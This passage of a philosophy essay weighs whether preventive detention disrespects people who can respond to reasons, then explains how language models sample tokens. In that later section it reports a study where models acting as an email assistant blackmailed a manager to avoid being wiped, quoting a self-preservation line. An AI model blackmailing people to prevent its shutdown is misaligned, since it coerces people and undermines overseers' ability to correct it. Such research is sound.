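Elzein also notes some evidence that dangerous people are as likely to commit crimes in prison as outside, although few studies have compared the two directly. If so, confining Mara may put other prisoners in danger instead of the man.

The restated charge adds a reason to prefer some of these alternatives. A warning or a visible officer gives Mara a further reason to hold back but leaves the response to her, and because she responds to reasons, it may well work. Such measures should come before confinement. If they fail, or if the state cannot provide them for everyone at risk, her claim has to be weighed against the victim's. Her claim seems strong enough to prevail if the harm is a bruise and the chance of it is small, but it would be much harder to defend if she were certain to kill someone.

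### Knowing how she would respond

In version B the state knows that Mara would respond badly. New would say that letting her respond anyway is an empty gesture. But her capacity is the same as in version A, since she would still recognise reasons to hold back and would react to some of them, though not to the ones she would have on Friday night. Steps 1 and 3 remain true.

Corrado's 2005 article *Responsibility and Control* (which shares its title with Fischer's 1982 paper) sets out the view of the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin. Slobogin accepts that detaining an ordinary criminal to prevent future crimes insults his autonomy. But he thinks detention is not degrading when it is certain that the person "will exercise his autonomy in the anti-social direction regardless of circumstance". His main example is a suicide bomber, whom no threat of punishment can deter. To test whether someone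 is undeterrable in this way, he suggests asking whether they would commit the crime even with a police officer at their elbow.

Mara would not, so even in version B she isn't undeterrable. The assessors know what she would do in the circumstances she is going to meet, but not that she would do the same in all circumstances. They can be certain about what she will do on one evening even if she is highly responsive to reasons, and on Slobogin's view the state would still insult her by detaining her.

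Suppose, though, that Mara were so committed to the assault that not even an officer would stop her. Corrado doubts that such people lose their claim to respect. He mentions Rachel Corrie, a young American protester killed in 2003 by an Israeli bulldozer she was trying to obstruct. If she stayed knowing that she would probably die, many people would admire her more. Yet by Slobogin's standard she would have been undeterrable. Corrado sees no morally neutral way to distinguish the resisters we admire from terrorists.

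He also objects that Slobogin has to treat a difference of degree as a difference in kind. Slobogin counts people as undeterrable if they are extremely reckless about being caught and severely punished. But every criminal takes some risk of this, and detention differs in kind from punishment. A slightly greater tolerance for risk can hardly justify detaining someone instead of punishing them.

These are good reasons to think that Mara keeps her claim in version B, but they do not show that her claim outweighs the man's safety. Because the assault is certain, a state that respects her claim knowingly leaves him unprotected, unless it can protect him in some other way.

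### Intention, imminence and the first step

If Mara has a claim to respond to the law for herself, that claim should weaken as she responds. It has lapsed by the time she swings her fist, but it is less clear what officials may do a day earlier.

Yaffe argues that we have a reason to wait until a crime is imminent, even if we are certain it will happen and could prevent it just as well now. His argument concerns what he calls "Deserved Preventions", cases in which part of the justification for harming someone is that they would have deserved it for the crime. A woman who kills an attacker and says "I just gave him what he deserved" offers this kind of justification.

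Strictly speaking, she is wrong, because he never committed the murder and so never deserved to die for it. Yaffe compares two sequences of events. In the first, nobody stops the attacker, he commits the crime, and he then suffers a harm he deserves. In the second, he suffers the same harm before he can commit the crime, so he doesn't deserve it. The second may still be better, because it spares the victim. But if we care about what people deserve, we should keep it as close as possible to the first, and it is closest if he is just about to act when he is harmed.

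Yaffe raises an objection to his own argument. A red shirt is more like red trousers than a green shirt is, but that doesn't give someone who needs trousers a reason to choose the red shirt. Likewise, a nearly deserved harm may simply be undeserved. He answers that people who are about to do wrong can have feelings close to guilt, which they can't have about a distant act. He supports this with research on how people value future rewards. Someone might value $100 at $10 when it is a year away, $11 when it is a day away, and the full amount when it arrives. He says only that the connection is suggestive. This support is rather weak, since looking forward to money is not much like feeling guilty.

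On Yaffe's view, a woman who kills an abusive partner in his sleep, because he will otherwise kill her, may be justified, but she still wrongs him in one respect and might have wronged him less by waiting.

This does not help Mara much. The state is confining her to protect the man, not because she would have deserved it. Yaffe himself thinks that if anything justifies detaining a child molester after his sentence, it is preventing harm to children. He also denies that respect for autonomy is a reason to wait.

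The restated charge gives a different reason for waiting. While officials have only a forecast, Mara has not responded to the law at all. If she decides on Monday to attack the man on Friday, she has responded provisionally, and officials could reasonably question her, warn him and watch her. But she can still change her mind, and she has good reason to.

Once she sets out with a weapon, she has begun to act on her answer, and Duff thinks the state may then coerce her. Yaffe describes similar theories of self-defence, in which attackers lose their right not to be killed through their "conduct and intention" together. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law, an attempted crime similarly requires a substantial step towards the crime as well as an intention, and people who completely and voluntarily give up the attempt are excused.

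A rule of this kind works well for an assault that an officer can interrupt, but badly for a bomb, because the police may have no time to act once the bomber sets out. The state may have to intervene at the stage of preparation, or even intention. It would still be acting on something the person had done, but before the person had finished responding to reasons.

### "Cannot" in court

American courts have tried to protect people like Mara by limiting some kinds of detention to people who lack control over what they do. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) concerned a 1994 Kansas law that allowed the state to confine people likely to commit sexual violence. The law applied only to people who had been convicted of or charged with a sexual offence and had a "mental abnormality" or "personality disorder" that made further offences likely.

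Leroy Hendricks had abused children since the 1950s, whenever he was not confined. In 1984 a court convicted him of offences against two 13-year-old boys. Shortly before his release in 1994, Kansas applied to confine him under the new law. He told the jury that when he was "stressed out" he could not control the urge to molest children. He knew it harmed them, and he hoped he would not do it again. The jury found beyond reasonable doubt that he met the law's definition.

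The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his confinement by five votes to four. The majority accepted that danger alone is ordinarily not enough for indefinite commitment. A state must also prove something else, such as a mental abnormality, that limits confinement to people whose impaired will makes them "dangerous beyond their control". Hendricks's admission distinguished him from other dangerous people, whom the state should perhaps deal with only through the criminal law.

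Michael Crane made no such admission. In 1993 he exposed himself to an attendant at a tanning salon, and half an hour later he grabbed a clerk in a video store by the neck and threatened to rape her. Kansas's own experts agreed that his disorder did not leave him unable to control his behaviour. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court set its "serious difficulty" standard, which requires enough difficulty in controlling behaviour to distinguish the person from a "dangerous but typical recidivist". The Court sent the case back to Kansas.

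Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting with one colleague, asked how a judge could explain this test to a jury, and whether jurors would have to find that Crane was "42% unable" to control himself. He also thought self-control was the wrong thing to look for, because a man with a will of steel who believes that every woman he meets is making advances to him is obviously dangerous.

Morse objects that the test mistakes someone who *does not* control himself for someone who *cannot*. As Corrado reports his argument, everyone has strong desires, but these don't compel anyone to act on them. An addict would not take drugs in front of a police officer, so he is able to refrain. In 1983 the American Psychiatric Association compared the line between an irresistible impulse and an impulse not resisted to the line between twilight and dusk. Morse thinks the question in such cases is whether the person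 is rational. If a sex offender is rational, the state should punish him and then release him. In *Against Control Tests for Criminal Responsibility* (2009), Morse accepts that some people find self-control harder than others and that "lack of control" has a meaning, but he sees no need for a separate legal test of it.

Corrado disagrees, and his reply closely fits Fischer and Ravizza's account. He separates a defect of reason, in which no ordinary amount of evidence would correct someone's beliefs, from a defect of control, in which someone would act on a desire in all but the most exceptional circumstances. An addict may understand his situation perfectly, hate his habit, and take the drug anyway. He recognises the reasons but hardly reacts to them. What matters is how great a risk he would take, not just whether he would stop for a police officer.

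This gives "cannot" a meaning beyond "does not". Repeated offending alone doesn't show that a man has a defect of control. We also need to know what he would have done if the reasons against offending had been stronger, which is difficult to find out. Hendricks's repeated offences after prison and treatment are some evidence of such a defect, and so is his regret, but neither shows whether he would have held back if he had been likely to be caught.

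Corrado himself objects that Kansas punished Hendricks before detaining him. If Hendricks could not control his conduct, he was not responsible for it and should not have spent nearly ten years in prison, and if he could, the state should not have detained him afterwards. In 1980, by Corrado's count, thirty states had an insanity defence that covered lack of control, but by 2004 only fifteen did. Kansas was not one of the thirty, so a defendant there could not use his lack of control to avoid prison, though the state could use it to keep him locked up afterwards.

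Fischer and Ravizza's weak reactivity sharpens the problem. If Hendricks needed only to have reacted to one imaginable reason to be responsible, then he almost certainly was, and he had the same claim as Mara to be left free to respond to reasons. If we require more, he may have lacked that claim, but then he also had an excuse. The state may choose either standard, but it should not apply a low one to punish him and a high one to detain him.

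Mara has no disorder, so a test of this kind would protect her if courts applied it honestly. But Morse (2002), in *Uncontrollable Urges and Irrational People*, points out that under the rules some dangerous people are neither punishable nor committable. When officials badly want to confine such a person, the test gives them a strong motive to claim that she cannot control herself, and the easiest evidence to offer is the forecast that she won't control herself.

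## Restraint if no one has free will

Free will sceptics hold that no one has the free will needed to deserve blame. On this view, Mara is no more responsible in that sense than Hendricks. Only the danger she poses would then seem to matter, and officials might not have to prove that she cannot control herself.

But sceptics usually deny only what Derk Pereboom calls basic desert, the idea that people deserve blame simply because they did something they understood to be wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good. A sceptic can still agree that Mara thinks about what to do, that she acts on reasons, and that she differs in both respects from someone with a severe mental illness.

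### From quarantine to confinement

Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, rejects punishment that rests on basic desert, but thinks the right to defend ourselves and others allows the state to confine dangerous people. If an intruder is about to kill you, you may knock him out with a golf club. But if he trips and you tie him up, you may no longer hit him, because you may do only the minimum harm needed for protection. Similarly, Pereboom thinks the state may keep a violent criminal away from people he would hurt, but may not make him suffer as well.

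Pereboom also compares dangerous people to carriers of disease, as Ferdinand Schoeman had done in 1979. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The state may quarantine someone with a deadly contagious disease, even a child who caught it before birth and is not responsible for it in any sense.
2. The right of self-defence justifies this, so it does not matter whether the carrier is to blame.
3. Some people are at least as dangerous because of what they are disposed to do.
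4. The state may therefore confine them too, even if no one is to blame for anything.

The comparison also limits what the state may do. A moderately dangerous disease may not justify quarantine, and a society that isolates sick people should try to cure them. Pereboom concludes that less serious criminal tendencies may call for something milder than detention, and that the state should prepare detainees to return to society.

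Gregg Caruso, another American philosopher, has developed this into a "public health-quarantine model". Public health officials try to prevent disease and use quarantine only when prevention fails. Caruso wants the state to treat crime the same way, dealing first with causes such as poverty, homelessness, abuse and unequal schooling. In *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*, Caruso (2023) says the state may limit a person's liberty only to defend people against a threat that person poses, and only by the least restrictive means. The state would therefore have to consider ordering Mara to stay away from the man who humiliated her before it considered detaining her.

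### Why the argument seems to reach Mara

Health officials can confine a disease carrier who has not yet infected anyone. As Shaw points out, they can even quarantine people who have been exposed to a disease but may not have caught it. Version A of Mara's story looks very similar, since the state confines a hundred people, about thirty of whom are harmless.

In *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, McCormick (2023) challenges Caruso's opposition to confining people who have not yet offended. In a passage that Caruso quotes, she argues that without basic desert everyone is innocent, including people who have committed violent crimes. She adds that if the state may still confine violent offenders, it is hard to see what prevents it from confining others who are likely to be violent.

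Caruso answers that people can also be innocent in the sense that they did not cause the harm. If Fred shot Bertrand, Sally is innocent of the shooting, and the state may not confine her for it, whatever we think about free will. This explains why a sceptic should care about convicting the right person. But it does not help Mara in version B, where she is a threat even though she has not caused an assault.

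Caruso also argues that screening people for violent tendencies can be invasive and often identifies the wrong people, and that governments would probably misuse a power to detain people who have not offended. He compares the causes of violence to the dials of a combination lock, which stays shut if only nineteen of its twenty dials are in place, so someone with most of the causes may still not become violent. He therefore supports the presumption of harmlessness and would ban the use of predictive technology to detain people before any offence.

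These reasons are strong in version A. Caruso thinks that because punishment does serious harm, the state should not punish people on the ground that they deserve it unless it can show beyond reasonable doubt that they have free will. Confinement also does serious harm, and a 70% forecast falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Farina, Lavazza and Levin (2023), in *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model*, add that doctors know how long a virus takes to develop and can test whether a patient is still infectious, but a parole board has no test for when a prisoner has become safe.

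Version B removes the uncertainty. Caruso comes closest to it with the example of a man who has unknowingly taken a drug that makes it virtually certain he will murder someone within a week. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for monitoring to be enough. Caruso would allow the state to detain him until the drug wears off, both because the murder is so likely and because the drug has undermined his responsiveness to reasons. Caruso thinks we should reason with competent people and leave them free, even to commit a crime, partly because we cannot tell in advance which reasons will move them.

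In version B the assessors can tell, at least for Friday night. If Caruso still wants to protect Mara, he has to rely on the moral claim that the state should let people respond to reasons if they are able to. This claim does not follow from the comparison with quarantine, because the state may isolate a traveller with Ebola even if she responds to reasons perfectly well.

Pereboom instead finds it reasonable, as Corrado proposed in 1996, that the state may detain a dangerous person who responds to reasons only if it can show that the person currently intends to do harm. Corrado suggested testing this on the case of Prosenjit Poddar, who told his therapist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist wanted Poddar detained, but a supervisor overruled him, and Poddar killed Tarasoff. The Supreme Court of California held that her family could sue because nobody had warned her. Pereboom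 thinks the state should have been able to detain Poddar, so that Tarasoff would not have had to protect herself. On this view, the state could never confine Mara for a bad score alone, but it might be able to if it proved that she planned to attack the man.

### Responsible people and dangerous people

Morse defends traditional limits that protect responsible people from preventive confinement, but these limits may protect nobody if scepticism about free will is true. Pereboom says that Corrado, John Lemos and Smilansky all object that his own proposal would bring too many people into the criminal justice system, including people who have not committed a crime.

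Corrado has also developed an alternative to quarantine, a system of "correction". Lemos (2024), in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, notes that correction also assumes people lack the free will needed for desert, and argues that on that assumption there is no reason to think it better than quarantine.

Smilansky thinks that a belief in desert would keep confinement within acceptable limits. Pereboom replies that it would not, because almost everyone agrees that the state may sometimes harm people who do not deserve it. The police would be allowed to kill the drugged man if that were the only way to stop him from shooting schoolchildren. Caruso has asked believers in deserved punishment about the drugged man, and reports that they would also detain him for the week. They too have to explain why their reason for detaining him does not extend to Mara.

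Sceptics can distinguish Mara from the drugged man by appealing to reasons-responsiveness, since they deny only that this capacity is enough for basic desert. Caruso uses it to decide what kind of threat someone poses and whether the state should reason with them or treat an illness. In practice, then, sceptics can keep the distinction between the responsible and the dangerous, though they give it another name. They still have to show that this distinction should limit whom the state confines, as well as how the state treats them.

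A related complaint is that the model likens offenders to carriers who cannot help infecting others. According to Farina and colleagues, its supporters hold that both groups "cannot avoid harming others" unless the state restrains them. If so, they openly assert what critics who make the disrespect charge accuse the state of implying.

But Pereboom's argument doesn't need this claim. It requires only that neither the carrier nor the offender deserves to suffer. He writes that some criminals cannot at present control the genetic and neural conditions that dispose them to crime, but that they may still be able to counteract the effects. A carrier cannot stop being infectious by deciding to, whereas Mara may hold back if someone gives her a good enough reason. The least-restrictive-means rule therefore requires the state to try reasoning with her first, if that might work. In version B reasoning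 might not work, and in that case the rule no longer distinguishes her from a carrier.

In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, Thomas Douglas rejects six arguments that preventive detention is always worse than quarantine in at least one respect. Some of these arguments rely on differences that exist only in some cases. Detention carries a stigma, for example, but so does HIV. Detention after a full punishment is undeserved, but so is most quarantine. Courts do nothing to make up for the undeserved hardship of quarantine, which undermines the reply that health authorities can leave questions of desert to the courts.

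This helps sceptics because it suggests that someone who accepts quarantine can't dismiss preventive detention without argument. But Douglas allows that detention may typically be worse. He thinks it may be disrespectful if officials overestimate someone's moral failings, or if they rely on facts the person isn't responsible for, such as age and sex. A sceptic would have to restate the second complaint, because in the basic-desert sense Mara is no more responsible for her past conduct than for her age. The sceptic could perhaps say that her past conduct shows how she responds to reasons, while her age shows only how other people have behaved.

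### Funishment

Smilansky also doubts that we have libertarian free will, but he thinks sceptics have not faced what acting on their view would mean. *Hard Determinism and Punishment* addresses hard determinists, who believe that determinism is true and rules out free will. If prisoners do not deserve to lose their liberty, he argues, the state must compensate them so generously that punishment becomes "funishment", something like a stay in a five-star hotel. Prison would then stop deterring people, crime would rise, and the state would have to confine and compensate more people. He calls this a "practical reductio" of hard determinism, because even hard determinists would have to regard the result as morally bad.

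Pereboom answered that detainees are owed decent conditions and help with rehabilitation, not luxury. Smilansky replied that a two-star hotel would not deter people either. Pereboom then pointed to Norway, where prisons are like two-star hotels but crime and reoffending are much lower than in the United States, though he accepts that the reasons are complex. He also argues that publicizing the state's detention policy will deter people as a side effect, which he calls "free general deterrence". For crimes this would not prevent, he would add fines and short prison sentences. Relatives who might murder for an inheritance, for example, could expect to lose their money.

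Farina and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Vitaly Kaloev lost his family in a plane crash in 2002 and killed the air traffic controller he blamed for it in 2004. He served two years in prison and never committed another crime. Quarantine would not justify holding him, because he was no longer dangerous after the killing. A fine or a short sentence would hardly have stopped him, although the prospect of a long sentence did not stop him either.

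Vilhauer (2024), in *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation*, thinks the example of Norway misses Smilansky's point. Even a comfortable prison takes away a great deal of liberty, and a state that takes this loss seriously might owe released prisoners a trust fund. If the fund were large enough, people would commit crimes to get it. Quarantine has the same problem. Governments paid people in quarantine during the Covid-19 pandemic, and if the payments had been too generous, young and healthy people might have infected themselves on purpose. The state needs a moral reason to pay less than it otherwise would, and that reason is deterrence. Because deterrence leaves restrained people with less compensation, a sceptic has to justify it.

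This seems right, and it makes confining Mara more expensive than sceptics may have expected. She has committed no crime, so compensating her generously would not reward a crime. People might pretend to be dangerous to get the money, but the state would still have less excuse for underpaying her than for underpaying a convicted offender.

### Respect without free will

The writer C. S. Lewis warned that if we stop asking what a criminal deserves, we see "a mere object, a patient, a 'case'" instead of a person with rights. Shaw answers with the example of Timothy, a harmless man who is not morally responsible because he has severe learning disabilities. To calm a mob, the authorities falsely claim that he carried out a violent attack and lock him in a secure hospital. They have plainly wronged him, although nobody claims he deserved anything for his actions. His rights must therefore depend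 on something other than responsibility, and Shaw thinks they belong to him as a person.

Vilhauer gives a similar answer by distinguishing two kinds of desert. Desert based on what we have done requires free will, but we also deserve some things just because we are persons, whether or not we have free will. Smilansky accepts that everyone deserves a minimum of well-being as a person, but argues that whether people can claim to have it restored depends on their conduct. People deserve clean air, for example, but cannot demand compensation for pollution they carelessly caused. Vilhauer replies that we keep some rights whatever we do. Pereboom disagrees with both, since he thinks all basic desert requires free will.

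Vilhauer adapts a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Rawls to find out what persons deserve from criminal justice. In Rawls's version, people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. Vilhauer has them assume they will be convicted of a crime. He thinks they would still agree to humane prisons for violent offenders, because without them society might collapse into a war of all against all. If they instead assumed they would be accused of a crime, they would agree to a standard of proof just low enough to prevent that collapse. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is enough, since countries that use it have not collapsed.

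The same reasoning seems to protect Mara. Suppose people chose the rules assuming that forecasters would later single them out. Even in version B, they would have no reason to agree to locking up sane adults who have committed no offence, because they could see that societies can survive without doing so.

A potential victim might object that Vilhauer's method of justifying restraint does not consider his interests. Vilhauer replies that the state intentionally harms the people it confines, but only fails to prevent harm to victims. That difference matters, but it is hard to see why it would justify ignoring victims' interests altogether. Vilhauer accepts that a method that considered both groups' interests might support a stricter system, though we could be less confident that the system was fair to the people it confined.

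### The complaint a sceptic can still make

Before sceptics can criticise the state, they have to explain how officials *ought* to have left Mara free if they could not have done so. Vilhauer suggests a different sense of "can", in which I can do something if, for all I know, I will do it. Officials deciding what to do about Mara do not yet know what they will decide, so it makes sense to tell them that they ought to leave her free.

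This sense of "can" doesn't support the claim that the state misdescribes Mara as unable to refrain. In version B she can refrain as far as she knows, but not as far as the assessors know. Neither she nor the assessors are mistaken, because they are relying on different information.

Sceptics also have to give up the idea that confinement deprives Mara of the chance to earn praise she would deserve in the basic sense. But the argument about fairness still applies to a state that deters people with the fines and short sentences Pereboom proposes.

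The best version of the objection for free will sceptics is that Mara is entitled to respond to the law for herself. In a passage that Caruso quotes, Vilhauer recommends that sceptics respect people "as rational agents rather than as free agents". They can then treat autonomy as freedom from the undue influence of other people, not from the laws of nature. Mara's upbringing and brain may determine what she decides on Friday, but she is still the one who weighs the reasons.

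Personhood alone does not support this complaint. Timothy is a person too, and so is a patient whom the state commits because of a severe mental disorder. Both have a right to humane treatment and honesty, but Mara's complaint depends on the capacity to respond to reasons, which they may not have. Her complaint would therefore still hold if no one had free will, as long as she had that capacity.

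It is less clear how much weight a sceptic can give this complaint. If the right of self-defence justifies isolating a rational and blameless traveller, it may also justify confining Mara when nothing milder would stop her. A sceptic can answer that the danger from Mara, unlike the danger from the traveller, depends on her own decision. That is a good reason to demand very strong evidence before confining her. But in version B the state has that evidence, so a sceptic must either leave the man in danger or accept that his safety outweighs her claim.

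## How a language model's output is computed and sampled

The disrespect charge has so far concerned people, but developers also restrain language models, for instance by training them to refuse some requests. Someone might object that a restrained model could have chosen otherwise. To judge that objection, we first need to know how a model produces an output and in what senses it could have produced a different one.

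### From scores to a token

A language model is a program that continues a text. It works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To answer a request, the computer running the model repeats four steps:

1. It gives the model's neural network the context, meaning all the text so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any part of the answer that already exists.
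2. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens.
3. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
4. The computer picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the context.

The process ends when the computer picks a special token that marks the end of the answer. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that the model keeps no memory between rounds. A pick can therefore affect later picks only by becoming part of the text.

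If token i has the score sᵢ, softmax gives it the probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the formula favours high scores.

Suppose the vocabulary has just two tokens, "comply" with a score of 2 and "refuse" with a score of 1. At T = 1, the formula gives "refuse" a probability of e / (e² + e), or about 27%. Lowering the temperature reduces this to about 12% at T = 0.5 and about 1 in 22,000 at T = 0.1, and the probability approaches 0 as T does. Raising the temperature to T = 2 increases it to about 38%. The formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0. At that setting, the software picks the token with the highest score without a random draw, which is called greedy decoding.

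Developers often rule out unlikely tokens before the draw as well. Under top-k sampling, the computer considers only the k most likely tokens. Under top-p sampling, it considers only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. If p is 0.7, the probability of "comply" at T = 1 already exceeds p, so the computer will never pick "refuse", even though the network's scores haven't changed.

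Users cannot always adjust these settings. According to documentation listed in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Google's models ignore users' values for temperature, top-k and top-p from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward. (That doesn't mean the models have stopped sampling.)

### What a seed fixes

The computer usually makes the random pick with a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed. Suppose that a seed of 7 produces 0.41, 0.88 and 0.15, and that the computer picks "comply" whenever the number is below 0.73. Three identical requests will then produce "comply", "refuse" and "comply". Anyone who restarts the generator with 7 and sends the same requests will get the same outputs in the same order, as long as the scores are also the same.

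In that case the 27% describes only what someone who doesn't know the seed should expect, much as the 70% in version A of Mara's story might reflect only the assessors' ignorance. If an operator instead took the random numbers from radioactive decay, the outputs would be undetermined on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, though a user could not tell the difference by reading them.

### Variation without a random draw

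A language model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. In September 2025, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes a test on the large model Qwen3-235B. The company sent the model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up only 78 times.

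All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Starting at the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every number to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers can still change the result slightly.

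That order depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests in one batch, and it splits up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in yours, even though no information passes between them. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is good evidence that the changing order had caused the differences. The count of 80 comes from one model and one request, so it is a poor guide to how much other answers vary.

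Rounding errors are tiny, so under greedy decoding they can change which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. On one hardware setup, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

A single changed token can have large effects, because it becomes part of the context for everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on competition mathematics problems at temperature 0, using twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across these combinations was about nine percentage points, and fell to zero when they stored and calculated with more precise numbers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that updates to drivers and software libraries can change the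 rounding.

Operators can remove most of this variation if they accept slower output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program many operators use to run models. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for a deterministic answer could cut a server's output by 56%, and suggests that this may be why people mostly use such modes for debugging and verification. The slowdown may be shrinking, since *CoRun* (2026) reports a method that is 15% to 324% faster than running every calculation in a fixed order.

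Engineers call all this "nondeterminism", but the outputs are not undetermined in the philosophers' sense. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again. Users can't predict the answers because they can't see the other requests.

The context also affects the output, usually much more than rounding does. Suppose the user mentions a weapon, and this raises the score of "refuse" from 1 to 1.5. At temperature 1, the probability of "refuse" rises from 27% to 38%. At temperature 0, the output is still "comply", because its score of 2 is higher.

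### When sampling hardly matters

A model that samples can still give the same answer almost every time. If "comply" had a score of 11 instead of 2, the probability of "refuse" would be about 1 in 22,000 even at T = 1.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, looked for this kind of behaviour in six models at a temperature of 1. They told a model how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. They then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted bias, gave the model the result, and repeated the cycle.

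A model that always scales up the result, answering 70 when given 7 heads in 10 flips, will eventually reach all heads or all tails and stay there. The more heads at the start, the more likely it is to end at all heads. If the model instead samples from a stable set of expectations about coins, the starting number makes no difference in the long run. GPT-4o-mini followed the first pattern, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B followed the second. When Cui and Yu asked about life expectancy instead, all the models followed the second pattern.

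They concluded that models can be nearly deterministic at a non-zero temperature, depending on the model and the task. The formula shows that this is possible, but the experiment is only indirect evidence that it happened, because a model whose answers varied evenly around 70 would drift to the same extremes in the same proportions. Asking a model the same question many times would have been a better test. The study also covered only two tasks, and only models from 2024.

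### Running the model again from the same point

A single token rarely determines whether a real model complies. Reasoning models write many sentences of working before they answer. To find out which of those sentences affected the answer, researchers can keep the text up to a certain sentence and have the model continue from there many times.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a fictional scenario in which a model is a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that a manager is about to wipe the system and that he is having an affair. From each of four models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. For each sentence in the reasoning, they kept everything before it, generated 100 new continuations at a temperature of 0.7, and measured how the mix of outcomes changed when a sentence with a different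 meaning replaced it.

The models often returned to a missing idea later, so the researchers separately examined continuations in which it never came back. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", made almost no difference to whether the model used blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues do not treat this as proof that self-preservation played no part, because the written reasoning may not match what happens inside the network.

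The researchers also tried inserting sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences hardly changed the rate of blackmail, but similar sentences that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. So a model may be able to continue very differently even if an outsider's attempt to make it do so fails.

In another experiment, a smaller model answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a professor favoured a wrong answer. The researchers copied the first part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced the reasoning a little at a time, although the reasoning never mentioned it.

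Resampling measures how likely each outcome is, given the text up to some point. In the simple example, about 27 of every 100 reruns would produce "refuse". Resampling can't show what would have happened in the original run, because each rerun uses new random numbers. In van Inwagen's replays, by contrast, God restores the whole universe.

### Keeping the noise and changing the context

Suppose the model complied, and someone asks whether it would have refused *on that occasion* if the user had mentioned a weapon. To answer, we have to change the context but keep the random part of the process as it was. The Gumbel-max method makes this possible by picking the token as follows:

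token = argmaxᵢ (sᵢ / T + gᵢ), where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

For each token i, the computer draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and converts it into a noise value gᵢ. It adds gᵢ to the token's score and picks the token with the largest total (the argmax). Each token's chance of being picked is exactly its softmax probability. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the output is deterministic once the noise is fixed.

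Suppose that at T = 1 the noise was 0.3 for "comply" and 0.9 for "refuse". The totals were 2.3 and 1.9, so the output was "comply". If the user had mentioned a weapon, the score of "refuse" would have been 1.5. With the same noise, its total would have been 2.4, and the model would have refused. Resampling in the new context would show only that a refusal had a 38% chance.

Chatzi and colleagues used the method on a story Llama 3 8B had written about a sea captain called Lyra. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again. With new noise, the story soon diverged from the original. With the original noise, it followed the original for several sentences, then diverged because of the name change alone. In the new ending, Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had lost everyone she cared about.

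They stored the state of the random number generator at every token so that they could repeat the noise. Reusing only the seed would fail for a run that starts partway through the text, because each token would get noise that was first used for a different token. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses a similar procedure to produce versions of a student's essay that would earn a different score.

If nobody recorded the noise, we can still infer something about it from the output. Because the model complied, the noise for "refuse" cannot have exceeded the noise for "comply" by more than 1. Given this limit, there is about a 15% chance that the model would have refused if the user had mentioned a weapon. The chance would be 38% if we ignored the fact that the model complied the first time.

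Ravfogel and colleagues did this for whole texts, and changed the model instead of the context. They edited GPT2-XL, an older model, to place the Louvre in Rome. They then took 75 texts in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris, inferred noise that could have produced them, and ran that noise through the edited model. The Louvre was in Rome in about 55% of the new texts and still in Paris in 45%. Other details changed too. In one text, the museum's founder became Pope Hadrian instead of Bernard le Gendre.

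These results depend partly on how the computer turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose the generator gives 0.70, and the computer picks "comply" for any number below 0.73. If the user had mentioned a weapon, the cut-off would have been 0.62, and the same number would have produced "refuse". Another program might pick "refuse" for numbers below 0.27, or below 0.38 if the user had mentioned a weapon. With 0.70, it would pick "comply" in both contexts. Each token has the same probability under both programs, so no amount of resampling could tell them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and defend their method partly by noting that researchers have long modelled human decisions in a similar way.

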